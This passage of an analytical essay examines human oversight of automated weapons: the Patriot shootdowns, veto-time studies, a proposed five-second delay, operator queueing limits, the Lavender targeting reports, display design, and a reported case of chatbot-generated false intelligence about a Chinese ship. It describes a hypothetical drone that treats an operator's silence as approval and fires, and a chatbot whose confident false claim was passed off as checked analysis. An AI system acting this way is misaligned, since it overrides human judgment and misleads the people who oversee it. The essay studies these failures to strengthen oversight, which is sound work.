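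Training made the crew even less likely to doubt the system. The British inquiry found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and that this crew's training had not focused on identifying false alarms. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), control officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to track everything else in the air. Hawley adds that operational tests had already shown that the software could misclassify aircraft, but training never covered this. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the US investigation found no negligence. The crew had followed its procedures, which makes the case more worrying for designers, since another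 crew with the same training would probably have fired too.

In terms of the calculation above, the crew was unlikely to judge that the engagement was wrong, so it was unlikely to stop the engagement however many seconds were left.

### Attempts to add a second look

After the Tornado was lost, commanders kept Patriot batteries in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that the system could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". Hawley believes they wanted a second look before each shot. The precaution failed in the same war, when radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile, but the Patriot missile's own seeker picked up a US Navy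 F/A-18, and the missile hit the aircraft and killed its pilot.

The standby step had added time to think, but the officer either did not know or did not remember what the next command would do. An Army board recommended a reprimand because the officer had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley considers this judgment hindsight and doubts that the launch crew ever knew it had engaged an F/A-18. McCarthy lists the ability to stop an engagement in progress among the requirements for preventing such accidents. The Patriot had that ability, but a crew that did not know it had engaged an F/A-18 would have had no reason to use it.

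The Air Force then took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Every shot now needed approval from an Air Force controller. That rule might have saved both aircraft had it been in place earlier, but ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for a battery to get approval. Hawley says that the decision in effect took the Patriot out of the fight. Fortunately, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at the areas the Patriots were protecting. As of 2017, the Air Force still had authority over Patriot shots.

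Other changes dealt with recognition more directly. The Royal Air Force's commander recommended that aircrews check their transponders with a controller after every take-off and that cockpits have a warning for every kind of transponder failure. The Army revised the Patriot's software and tested a larger command post at battalion level, because it had come to doubt that two people in a van could manage engagements alone. Instructors began to include incidents like those of 2003 in training and to teach crews how to question the system's labels, but the Army did not lengthen the training much. In a 2006 test of the new software, crews still shot down simulated friendly aircraft too often, and Hawley reported in 2017 that such errors still occurred when tests departed from the script.

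### Strike decisions in 4 or 15 seconds

In an experiment, researchers can give a crew twice as long to decide and keep everything else the same, so they can see how the extra time affects the crew's performance. They can't learn this from a single shootdown.

Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, tested 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels. Each played a drone operator deciding whether to attack a group of enemies. An attack was clearly justified in some scenarios and clearly wrong in others, and in the rest participants had to weigh a military gain against harm to civilians or infrastructure. They had 15 seconds to decide in half of the blocks and 4 seconds in the other half, and they worked both with and without AI advice.

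Participants rarely got the clear cases wrong. They failed to attack in about 4% of the scenarios that called for it and attacked in about 2% of those that ruled it out. In the morally difficult scenarios, they attacked 60% of the time. The type of scenario is the only factor the researchers report as affecting attack rates. Time pressure slightly lowered how responsible people felt, from an average of 73 with 15 seconds to 71 with 4, on a scale from −100 to 100. AI advice lowered it from 75 to 69.

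Salatino and colleagues treat the lower ratings under time pressure as evidence that hurried people rely too much on machines. That inference seems weak, because a person can feel slightly less responsible and still make the same choice. Salatino and colleagues also do not report how often participants followed wrong advice in this experiment.

*Split-Second Decisions*, a closely related experiment, tested this directly by making some of the AI's suggestions obviously wrong. Cadets and officers again decided on strikes under high or low time pressure. They were more likely to make a wrong or morally questionable choice when the AI recommended it. The researchers expected high time pressure to strengthen this effect, but they detected no increase. This doesn't prove that time pressure has no effect, but it is evidence against the common claim that haste by itself makes people defer to a machine.

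To choose the difficult scenarios for *Split-Second Decisions*, the researchers had five expert officers sort 128 situations and a second group of five consider the hardest 55. They kept 15 in which at least one officer would attack. The experts chose to attack only 20% of the time. Both experiments had 15 scenarios of each type, so they probably used the same set. If so, the 36 participants in Brussels attacked about three times as often as the experts, a far bigger difference than any the researchers attribute to the deadline. Experience might explain it, although the experts were rating scenarios rather than playing through them.

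Other studies suggest the opposite. Salatino and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Tatasciore and Loft in which participants assigned unmanned vehicles to missions and could accept or reject automated advice. Participants caught fewer of the automation's errors when they had 12 seconds instead of 25. Salatino and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Rieger and Manzey in which people searched luggage X-rays for 4.5 or 9 seconds. Participants agreed with many incorrect recommendations, but time pressure affected their performance whether or not a machine helped them. The luggage study is therefore better evidence that haste makes people search less well than that it makes them defer more to a machine.

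The results may differ because some errors take longer to check than others. An operator can reject an obviously wrong recommendation to bomb civilians in a moment, so they may do as well with 4 seconds as with 15. Finding a better vehicle for a mission means comparing several options, and an operator who runs out of time has little choice but to accept the advice. If so, time pressure becomes dangerous when operators have less time than they need to check the machine's answer, and designers should measure how long that check takes for each kind of error they expect.

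The Brussels task was also easier than a real veto in two ways. Participants reviewed each scenario before the AI's advice appeared, so they could form their own view first, while the Patriot crew saw the label and the object together. If a participant ran out of time, the program moved on to the next scenario, whereas a weapon under veto control would have fired.

### A five-second minimum

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, wants Congress to require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the engagement itself. The group set out this proposal in 2026 in *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*.

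The rule would apply by default to attacks on people and on platforms such as ships or vehicles. It would exempt defences against incoming munitions, such as systems that protect tanks from rockets within milliseconds and systems that shoot down artillery shells. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's longer policy paper adds that they would have to notify Congress. Military services and commanders could always require more than five seconds.

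The group bases its number mainly on two studies. One is a 2017 laboratory study by Lu, Coster and de Winter of how long drivers in automated cars need to become aware of the traffic around them. The group concludes from it that people gain almost no useful awareness in under 3 seconds and keep improving until about 7 seconds, after which more time adds little. The other is a 2011 Canadian military study by Bryant and Smith of aids that help soldiers tell friend from foe. The group says it found that delays of about 10 seconds in updating positions made identification significantly worse. The group treats 10 seconds as the point beyond which waiting does real harm, and sets its own figure well below that.

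The driving research applies to the start of the time budget. Drivers who have stopped paying attention have to look up, find the other cars and work out what is about to happen, and an operator whose console has been quiet for hours has to do something similar. *Ethical Decision Making Under Time Pressure*, an online experiment with 61 people, suggests that very short deadlines worsen decisions. Participants watched a simulated automated car and could make it change lanes when pedestrians appeared. They were more likely to steer into a group of five people when they had one second before impact than when they had two or three.

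A driver sees the road directly, but the Patriot crew was looking at a false symbol and could have discovered the error only with evidence from elsewhere. Finding out that a machine has mislabelled something takes longer than regaining awareness of a scene, so the driving figures are closer to a lower limit for noticing and understanding than to an estimate for the whole task.

The position-data study applies even less well here, because it was about the age of the information rather than the time people had to think. An operator who thinks for 10 seconds in front of a display that keeps updating still has fresh data. The finding is a good reason to require fast updates, but it provides little evidence about the drawbacks of a longer veto window.

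Five seconds is very tight even on the group's own reading. If pressing stop takes one second and the link and the abort take another, as in the drone example, the operator has three seconds to notice, understand and decide, which is when the group believes awareness only begins to form. Citing the Patriot shootdowns, its policy paper also states that an operator with 10 seconds or less cannot process and override a recommendation, which would seem to rule out five seconds as well. The group concedes that its minimum would not have fixed that problem, but argues that it would make a fix possible, along with better training and displays. If the British inquiry's figure of one minute is right, the Tornado is a poor example for the proposal, because the Patriot crew had twelve times the minimum and still fired.

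The exemption for defences against incoming munitions creates another problem, because the Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an incoming munition. If the exemption depends on how the software classifies a target, a misclassification would remove the safeguard when the operator needs it. Congress could avoid this by exempting particular weapons in particular places, but it would still be hard to decide whether to exempt a system like the Patriot, which defends against both missiles and aircraft.

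A minimum delay also does not require human approval. The group says its rule would make such approval the normal case, but a weapon that waited five seconds and then fired unless someone objected would satisfy a bare time limit. In a hypothetical case published by the Modern War Institute at West Point, a drone predicts that an enemy vehicle will enter a residential area in 15 seconds and requests permission to strike. The operator is still deliberating when the drone fires with one second left, killing six noncombatants. The operator had nearly three times the proposed minimum, but the strike went ahead because the drone counted the lack of an answer as approval.

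The main military objection to such a delay is that an American weapon that must wait five seconds could lose the exchange if China or Russia fields weapons that fire as soon as they find a target. The Modern War Institute article argues more broadly that requiring a person to authorise each attack gives up part of the advantage of autonomy, because human thinking is slower and prone to mistakes.

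Americans for Responsible Innovation replies that the exemptions and waivers cover the cases in which seconds matter. It adds that US forces already operate with slow data links, and that fast systems such as the Navy's Aegis air defence still give supervisors a few seconds to intervene. The point about slow links is weak, since a legal delay would come on top of them. The exemptions are a better answer, but they also limit what the rule can achieve. A five-second delay would do no harm when the target is a parked missile launcher or a building, and the operator could usually have had several minutes. The rule would not apply to an incoming missile. It would matter most in cases between these two, such as when a fast boat is closing on a ship, but a commander could waive it there.

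A legal minimum would still help, because a commander who wanted to go below it would have to give a reason. But five seconds should not become designers' target. A better law would require each programme to measure how long its own operators take to recognise and stop a wrong engagement, and to show that the veto window is long enough for most of them. For the base in the example, that might mean allowing automatic fire only at drones slower than 100 m/s until the radar can detect drones further out.

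## How many decisions one operator can check

The operator in the drone example had 35 seconds to veto an engagement with a drone flying at 50 m/s. Suppose five such drones appear at once, one of them belongs to the base, and the veto window is still 35 seconds. As before, the operator needs 8 seconds to judge each alert, and a stop takes effect 2 seconds later. If the friendly drone is first in the list, the stop takes effect after 10 seconds, with 25 to spare. If it is fourth, the stop takes effect with one second left. If it is last, the stop takes effect after 42 seconds, which is 7 seconds too late.

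### Fan-out

Robotics researchers call the number of machines that one person can manage fan-out. It depends on neglect time, which is how long a machine can work without attention, and interaction time, which is how long the operator spends on it at each visit:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If a machine can work unattended for 100 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention, the operator can tend to five others before returning to it. The fan-out, the number of machines one operator can handle, is therefore six.

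The formula assumes that machines need help one after another, but two may need it at once, and one then has to wait. A common correction adds the average waiting time, including the seconds the operator takes to recall what that machine was doing, to the interaction time. With an average wait of 20 seconds, the fan-out in the example drops from 6 to 3.5, so the operator should have three machines.

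*Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that Olsen and Wood found little benefit beyond about eight robots in early experiments with simulated search robots, though the two researchers expected that number to depend heavily on the task. Designers still use the fan-out formula. *FleetScape* (2026) applied it to inspection drones that each needed attention about every 263 seconds. Replanning a route took 51 seconds, taking manual control took 38, and relaunching a drone after charging took 5. Those figures imply a fan-out of roughly 9 to 12 drones per operator.

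Average workload can make an operator's job look easier than it is. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that one person helping ten robots to learn a task would be busy 8.5% to 31% of the time, depending on the task, but warns that these averages put no limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting times. A weapon's countdown keeps running while the operator is busy, whereas a laboratory robot can pause until someone is free.

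### Proposals as a queue

For vetoes, it is more useful to treat the machine's proposals as a queue. If each review takes 20 seconds, two proposals a minute occupy two thirds of the operator's time, three occupy all of it, and four would need 80 seconds of work in every minute. Waiting times rise steeply well before that point:

| Proposals per minute | Share of operator's time | Average wait before a review starts |
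|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 5 s |
| 2 | 67% | 20 s |
| 2.5 | 83% | 50 s |
| 2.7 | 90% | 90 s |
| 3 | 100% | Keeps growing |
| 4 | 133% | Keeps growing |

These figures come from standard queueing theory and assume that proposals arrive at random and that every review takes exactly 20 seconds. If review times vary a lot, the waits can double.

Suppose each proposal has a 60-second countdown, and the operator checks proposals in order but skips any with less than 20 seconds left. If two proposals arrive a minute, about 6% would go unchecked, even though the operator would be idle more than a third of the time. If four arrive a minute, at least a quarter would go unchecked.

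Those proposals would lapse under approval control, but under veto control at least 60 attacks an hour would go ahead without anyone checking them.

The operator can also keep up by checking each proposal less thoroughly. Cutting each review to 15 seconds would let the operator clear four proposals a minute, and the log would record that a person had looked at every one.

### One commander and a hundred robots

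The best-known field evidence on one person supervising many vehicles comes from OFFSET, a DARPA programme that sent swarms of small drones and ground robots through mock towns. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can. They studied one team at the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. A commander in a virtual-reality headset started prepared mission plans and gave orders, such as to survey a building, and software could choose which vehicles to send. In one two-hour shift, the commander deployed 103 different vehicles, some of them simulated.

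Over twelve shifts, the researchers recorded the commanders' heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, along with the noise around them. Software turned these measurements into a workload score every five seconds, and a score of 60 or more out of 100 counted as overload. An eye tracker would not fit with the headset, so for visual workload the researchers used an average from a model of a different task. This is a serious gap because the job consists largely of watching a display.

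The score reached overload in 377 of 12,181 estimates, or 3.1%. Four shifts had no overload, but the figure was 16.2% in one busy 35-minute period when visitors were watching. The longest unbroken overload lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds. At two proposals a minute, eight would have arrived in that time.

That spell came while the radio network was failing and the team was restarting with just 30 simulated vehicles, so the size of the swarm does not explain it. One commander also felt "red lined" when picking each vehicle by hand because the software could not be trusted to choose them. In an interview for Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Adams credits the low workload to vehicles that recover from problems on their own and need a person less than once every ten minutes, which is a long "neglect time" in fan-out terms.

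Both commanders had helped to develop the system, and other people swapped batteries and monitored safety. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET team, which divided the human work into five roles and whose commander did not directly command the swarm. More importantly for veto control, the two commanders had little to check, because printed codes that the robots' cameras could read easily stood in for enemies, civilians and bombs. Adams and colleagues expect that more identification errors might increase the workload. The exercise is good evidence that one person can direct a hundred robots, but it doesn't show how many attacks one person can judge.

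*Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the number of drones changes. Thirty-four people recruited online watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and participants had to name its colour. Adding or removing two drones between clips made little difference to accuracy. After an increase of eight or more, participants did worse than when they had already been watching the larger number. After small reductions, they tended to report a higher workload than the new number alone would explain. The task is far from a real mission, but the results suggest that an operator who can cope with twelve drones may still struggle when the number jumps from four to twelve.

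### How long did Israeli personnel spend on each target?

The most disputed case of hurried checking involves Lavender, software that the Israeli military used in Gaza to score how likely people were to belong to a militant group. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972, an Israeli-Palestinian magazine, that the army had approved using Lavender's lists without requiring officers to examine the underlying intelligence. In the extract published by Longreads (2024), one source described personnel as a "rubber stamp" who spent about 20 seconds on each target, only to check that the person was male.

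According to Fortune (2024), the report said that the list had as many as 37,000 people on it at one point and that Israeli intelligence knew the system was only 90% accurate. Fortune could not verify the accounts of the unnamed sources. If they are right, spending longer on each target would not have helped much. Checking a target's sex catches hardly any of the errors in a list of suspected militants, because a man whom the software had wrongly marked would pass.

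The Conversation reports that the Israeli military replied that analysts must conduct "independent examinations" to verify that each target is lawful. The same article cites an earlier report in which an Israeli intelligence official called human review of every AI-generated target "not feasible at all". Both the military's statement and the sources' accounts could be true, because the military was stating the rule and the sources were describing what they say people did.

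A later Washington Post investigation, *Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024, republished by the NZ Herald), found that vetting a recommendation from Lavender or Gospel, a related system, took between three minutes and five hours. Relying largely on this article, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) conclude in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were "likely incorrect". They think the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had decided to accept.

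That conclusion seems too strong. Dwoskin also reports that the military cut the required human intelligence for a Lavender target from two pieces to one at the start of the war, and that some poorly trained soldiers attacked people without corroborating the software's prediction. Dwoskin and Abraham both report that at times the only check was whether the target was male. Twenty seconds was probably not the norm for all vetting, but both investigations describe cases in which people barely checked. Both relied heavily on anonymous sources, and only detailed records of the reviews could establish how common such cases were.

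The queue calculation suggests that understaffing does not fully explain the short reviews. An Israeli historian quoted by Dwoskin calculated that the military was hitting about two targets a minute at the height of the bombing. Checking every target at that rate would require one person on duty at all times if each check took 20 seconds, six if it took three minutes, and 600 if it took five hours. Dwoskin reports that the targeting centre had about 300 staff, working around the clock. If 100 of them had been vetting at any moment, they could have averaged 50 minutes per target. This is a rough upper limit, since many of them had other work and not every target came from the software.

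*Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) calls this an induced scarcity of time, because the pressure came from commanders rather than from an approaching missile. It cites a source who said that staff "are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* adds fatigue and automation bias as likely causes. Hiring more analysts would do little to relieve the pressure for output, because commanders could ask for more targets.

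### Caps, ranking, slowing and a second operator

The most direct remedy is to cap how many proposals can be open at once. The cap is the countdown divided by the review time. With a 60-second countdown and 20-second reviews, the operator can have three proposals open and still check each in time. The software would hold back the 6% that would otherwise go unchecked. If slow or tired operators need 30 seconds per review, the cap falls to two.

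Holding proposals back does little harm if the targets are buildings that will still be there tomorrow. During a mass drone attack it could get people killed, so someone has to decide beforehand whether the weapon may fire unchecked once the queue is full. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) accepts that some safeguards must give way when defenders have only seconds, but wants deliberate friction in planned strikes, where mistakes are irreversible and there is usually time to avoid them.

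Ranking proposals helps the operator spend time where it matters most. One simple score multiplies the chance that a proposal is wrong by the number of people an error would harm. A 2% chance of error with ten civilians nearby scores 0.2, while a 10% chance with one bystander scores 0.1, so the operator should check the first proposal sooner even though the software estimates a lower chance of error for it. The weakness is that the software may be wrong while reporting high confidence, as the Patriot was about the Tornado, and such an error would sink to the bottom of the list. Designers can reduce this risk by mixing in some low-ranked proposals at random and by moving up any that other evidence contradicts. Talbert also warns that options the software filters out never reach the commander. A ranked list should therefore keep its lower entries visible.

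Before the queue reaches its cap, the software can also release proposals further apart or, where the threat allows, lengthen the countdown. Hunt and colleagues found that sudden jumps in workload hurt accuracy most, which is a reason to release a backlog gradually after a quiet period.

If proposals arrive at four a minute, a second operator who takes half of them would bring the load back to two thirds for each operator. Dividing the work also creates some extra work, though. In the last OFFSET shift, two commanders split the town. One felt that the workload fell, while the other felt that it rose because they had to talk more and work out which of them had caused activity near the boundary.

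Talbert proposes using a second person differently, with one person finding the target and another authorising the attack. This adds an independent judgment to each decision but doesn't increase the number of proposals the unit can check, because every proposal passes through both people. Talbert also wants whoever authorises a strike to state the reason in one sentence. If that adds 10 seconds to a 20-second review, a unit with a 60-second countdown would have to lower its cap from three open proposals to two.

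## What the system must tell the operator

An operator who spends 20 seconds reviewing a proposal can use that time well only if the screen shows information that might change their mind. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado saw an icon for an incoming missile and little to suggest how weak the evidence for a missile was.

But each extra item takes time to read. If two proposals arrive each minute, adding 7 seconds to a 20-second review would raise the average wait before a review starts from 20 seconds to about two minutes. Designers therefore need to know which error each item prevents and how much attention it takes.

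### Seven items of feedback

Operators need to see which control mode the system is in, approval or veto. In *A Socio‑Technical Feedback Loop for Responsible Military AI Life‑Cycles*, Heijnen, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues describe an imaginary base that guards its gate against car bombs with rapid-fire guns. The guns can fire automatically inside a set zone once a guard has given the order, and the base can't always keep its own staff out of that zone. If the next guard doesn't know about the order, a colleague could walk into the line of fire. A mode indicator in a fixed place takes almost no attention to read, but people may stop noticing it for the same reason, so the console should also make each new operator confirm the mode at the start of a shift.

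Showing the operator the system's next intended action, such as "engage track 14", prevents surprises. If the screen also highlights track 14 on the map, the operator is less likely to stop the wrong engagement when two symbols overlap. The operator can read one proposal at a glance, but six take much longer, so it makes sense to show the most urgent in full and the rest as a short list.

The reasons for a label help an operator notice when it rests on weak evidence. They take longer to read than anything else on the screen, and reading a full account of how the software reached its answer would use up the whole veto window in most cases. A short version could name the sensors that support the label and those that contradict it. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence science agency, gives an example from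 earlier work by Lyons. Someone who knows that a robot combines satellite images with data from ground sensors will know to doubt its conclusions when the ground sensors have been compromised.

Showing the operator how uncertain an output is keeps them from treating a guess as a fact. An operator can read a percentage quickly but needs longer to decide what to do about it, especially if they don't know what it measures.

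The age of the data matters because targets and bystanders move. A fishing boat travelling at 5 m/s could be 200 m from where it was reported 40 seconds ago. With only a time stamp, the operator has to work out that distance, but a circle that grows around the boat's symbol shows it directly. The operator also needs to know where the data came from, to avoid counting the same evidence twice. If two reports of a hostile drone come from the same radar, the second doesn't confirm the first.

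A countdown of the remaining veto time keeps the operator from vetoing too late and from spending effort on an engagement that nobody can stop any more. However, moving numbers draw the eye, so several countdowns can distract the operator from one another and from the camera image. Sorting the proposals by time left would let the operator watch only the top one.

Finally, the system must confirm that the weapon has carried out a command. A symbol that changes as soon as the operator presses stop shows only that the button works. The weapon may not have received the command, or may have received it too late to abort. The screen should therefore show "stopped" only when the weapon reports that it has stopped, and the system should sound an alarm if that report doesn't arrive on time. This design demands much of the operator's attention only when something fails.

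Mode, next action, countdown and confirmation are short enough to stay on screen all the time. The other three can appear in condensed form, with details on request. A hurried operator may not request them, so evidence that contradicts the label should appear without a click.

### The transparency model

Researchers call this kind of information transparency. The best-known scheme for organising it is the situation-awareness-based agent transparency model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues published in 2014. An "agent" here is software that plans or acts with some independence. The model builds on Endsley's theory that people become aware of a situation by perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. It sorts what an operator should know about an agent into three levels, shown here for the gun on the invented ship:

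- Level 1 covers what the agent is doing: its status, its goal and the action it proposes. The gun is about to engage track 14.
- Level 2 covers why, including the constraints and trade-offs behind the choice. Track 14 is low and fast, and has not answered the transponder signal.
- Level 3 covers what the agent expects to happen and how uncertain that is. The gun will probably hit track 14 about 1 km from the ship, but the track could be the ship's helicopter with a faulty transponder.

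Chen and colleagues don't require every level in every situation. According to Bhaskara, they suggest that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and the projected outcome. That advice seems risky for a gun under veto control, because it would leave out the missing transponder reply, the only fact on the list that the operator could check with somebody else. The countdown and the confirmation also don't fit the model well, because it covers the agent's plans more than the operator's commands.

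### Experiments with several unmanned vehicles

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) tested the model with people who played the operator of a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended one plan and offered a second as a backup. Participants chose between them, considering factors such as the vehicles' speed and sensors. The agent's recommendation was wrong in three missions out of eight because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or new intelligence.

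Every participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. The lowest level showed only the basic plan. The middle level added the agent's reasons, as text and as a wheel-shaped graphic whose wedges stood for factors such as speed and coverage. The highest level added uncertainty, such as a note that the effect of fog on a vehicle's speed was unknown.

Performance improved with transparency, and response times and workload did not increase. Bhaskara reports that when the agent was right, participants who saw its reasons accepted its advice 87% of the time, an increase of 11% over the basic plan. Adding uncertainty raised acceptance to 89%, so most of the benefit came from the reasons.

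These results are encouraging, but they may not carry over to a weapon's console. The 87% and 89% measure how often people accepted good advice, whereas a veto depends on how often they reject bad advice. The agent also gave bad recommendations three times in eight, far more often than any system a navy would buy. That error rate gave people a strong incentive to read the agent's reasons, and operators might not bother if only three recommendations in 8,000 were bad.

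Bhaskara compares this experiment with four others from 2015 and 2016, and the combined results are less clear. In one of them, participants guided a convoy through a simulated town while an agent suggested route changes. Giving a reason, such as dense fog ahead, made their decisions only marginally more accurate. Adding the age of the report made them no more accurate, and the researchers thought it had created ambiguity. Fog reported an hour ago, for example, may have cleared or got worse. The result is a reason to avoid a bare time stamp, but not to avoid showing age in a form that people can use, like the growing circle around the boat.

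In another experiment, participants monitored a robot that accompanied a squad of soldiers and answered questions during the task that tested their awareness of the situation. They understood the situation better when the screen showed the robot's reasons and predicted outcomes, but the improvement disappeared when the screen also showed uncertainty. Findings on trust and ease of use were inconsistent too. Participants in Mercado's experiment rated the system easier to use when it showed reasons and uncertainty, while in a similar experiment by Stowers and colleagues, showing uncertainty lowered those ratings.

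Bhaskara concludes that too much information may overwhelm operators. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, raises the same risk in its study of interfaces for autonomous weapons. In two of the five experiments that Bhaskara reviewed, extra information worsened performance, but participants did not report a higher workload. If that pattern holds for weapons, designers have to count errors to find out whether a screen is too crowded, because asking operators how busy they feel won't reveal it.

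Later reviews are somewhat more favourable. They generally link transparency to more accurate use of automation, without slower decisions or a higher perceived workload, but also find that the right design depends heavily on the task. Some of the newer evidence comes from professionals. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) asked 34 ships' navigators to interpret information from a system that steers a vessel clear of collisions and shallow water. Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that transparency affected the navigators' situation awareness and performance but not their mental workload. Operators usually have more time to read such information when a ship is on a collision course than when a drone is flying at 100 m/s.

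### Explanations when time is short

In 2021, Jasper van der Waa and colleagues at TNO studied whether people use explanations when they are under pressure. They built a simulation of medical triage in which a health professional and a software agent had to divide scarce resources among patients. They compared three arrangements that gave the agent different amounts of autonomy, and in each the agent could explain its decisions.

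The professionals hardly used the explanations during the task, although they called them useful afterwards. Time pressure may have been the reason, or they may have trusted the agent too much. They felt in control when they could quickly see the consequences of a decision, but less in control and less responsible when the consequences came much later.

Both results matter for weapons, although triage by doctors is very different from targeting and people can feel in control when they aren't. An explanation that operators praise in an interview may have had no effect on what they did, so a test should record whether they looked at it and whether it changed their decision. If people feel responsible mainly for what they can see happen, a commander who sets limits hours before an attack may need feedback on its results more than the operator who watches it on camera.

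A display can also weaken control by leaving the operator too little to decide. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people recruited online monitored a delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each time, they saw six possible actions and had up to seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. For some participants, a support system greyed out the actions it classified as unsafe, leaving four, two or one available.

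People left with a single option decided faster and better than those with two or six, but felt less responsible when the drone crashed. Those with two options felt about as responsible as those with six and did no better. The gain in accuracy is unsurprising, because the support system never removed the right answer in the first nine emergencies. In the tenth, every action led to a crash. Participants could always reject all the options, but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions. A console that shows one proposed target with one large button comes close to the single-option version, so a designer who wants operators to make real decisions should make at least one other useful response, such as "hold and look again", just as easy to choose.

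### When 95% means 28%

Suppose the ship's software flags 95% of hostile contacts and mistakenly flags 5% of harmless ones. A supplier could fairly call it 95% accurate. In the waters the ship is patrolling, one contact in fifty is hostile.

Out of 1,000 contacts, 20 are hostile. The software flags 19 of them, along with 49 of the 980 harmless contacts, so only 19 of the 68 flagged contacts, or about 28%, are hostile. An operator who saw "95%" next to a flagged contact's symbol would probably take it as the chance that the contact is hostile, and would overestimate that chance by a factor of more than three.

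The same sum is quicker with odds. The software is 19 times as likely to flag a hostile contact as a harmless one (95 ÷ 5), so a flag multiplies the odds by 19. One hostile contact in fifty means odds of 1 to 49. After a flag they are 19 to 49, which again is 28%. The result depends heavily on how common hostile contacts are:

| Share of contacts that are hostile | Chance that a flagged contact is hostile |
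|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95% |
| 1 in 10 | 68% |
| 1 in 50 | 28% |
| 1 in 500 | 4% |

The first row shows how a misleading score can reach a console without anyone being careless. Developers often test software on a set with equal numbers of hostile and harmless examples, since real attacks are rare. On such a set, 95% of the flags are correct. That figure no longer holds when the ship sails into waters full of fishing boats. Patriot crews had the same problem in 2003, when friendly flights far outnumbered missiles.

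A better display would give the chance that this contact is hostile, along with the assumption behind it: "About 3 in 10 flags like this are correct, if 1 contact in 50 is hostile." The display should include the assumption because nobody knows the real share of hostile contacts, and it can change within minutes. If the software still used 1 in 50 when a mass attack began, it would make real attackers look doubtful. The commander could set the assumed share before each patrol, and the display could show how the chance changes if that share is wrong. If the commander has no basis for an estimate, it would be more honest to show the evidence without a percentage.

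A flagged contact has a 28% chance of being hostile, 14 times the 2% chance before the software analyzed it, and only about one of the 932 unflagged contacts is hostile. The flag is therefore useful for choosing which contacts to examine with a camera, but it is weak grounds for shooting.

Suppose the camera's software has the same error rates as the radar's and errs independently of it. It would also flag about 18 of the 19 hostile contacts but only two or three of the 49 harmless ones, raising the chance that a contact flagged by both is hostile to about 88%. But if both misclassify the same objects, such as small, fast boats that resemble drones, the second flag adds almost nothing. The operator can't judge how much the second flag adds without knowing where each piece of evidence came from.

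### The report about a Chinese ship

The same problem arises with written intelligence, and a reader further up the chain of command has even less chance of spotting it. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN on September 18, 2026, describes a case from that spring, during the war with Iran. An intelligence report circulated across the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and the military made plans to intercept the ship.

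*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises the account four unnamed sources gave CNN. An analyst at a special operations command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined open sources with classified intercepts and got the cargo wrong. The analyst then had AI write up the answer in the military's usual format for such reports. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and called off the operation. One source said the episode "almost started a war".

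CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, and neither the Pentagon nor the command responded to its questions. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, adds that the CNN report leaves open exactly how the analyst used AI to reach the conclusion and how officials eventually found the error. It is too early to say which safeguard would have caught the error. Keating calls the case an apparent textbook example of automation bias. The analyst may have shown that bias, but the commanders who received the analyst's report may not have known that there was any AI advice they could defer to.

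The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* describes the report as formatted like any other. Readers of a standard report usually assume that an analyst has weighed the sources, so the second use of AI made an unchecked answer look checked. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that long before AI, bad intelligence officers failed to question where their data came from. Schneider thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident while seeing less of where the data comes from.

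The remedy is to attach each claim's origin to it and keep it attached through every summary and change of format. For the ship, the line about nuclear components might have carried a note such as "Inferred by a chatbot from the manifest and intercepts. No source states this. No analyst has checked it." A commander could read that in a few seconds and would have found it hard to launch aircraft without asking a question first. Most of the extra work falls to the analyst, who has to record which statements came from a source, which from software and which from their own judgment. Software could record much of this automatically when it drafts the text.

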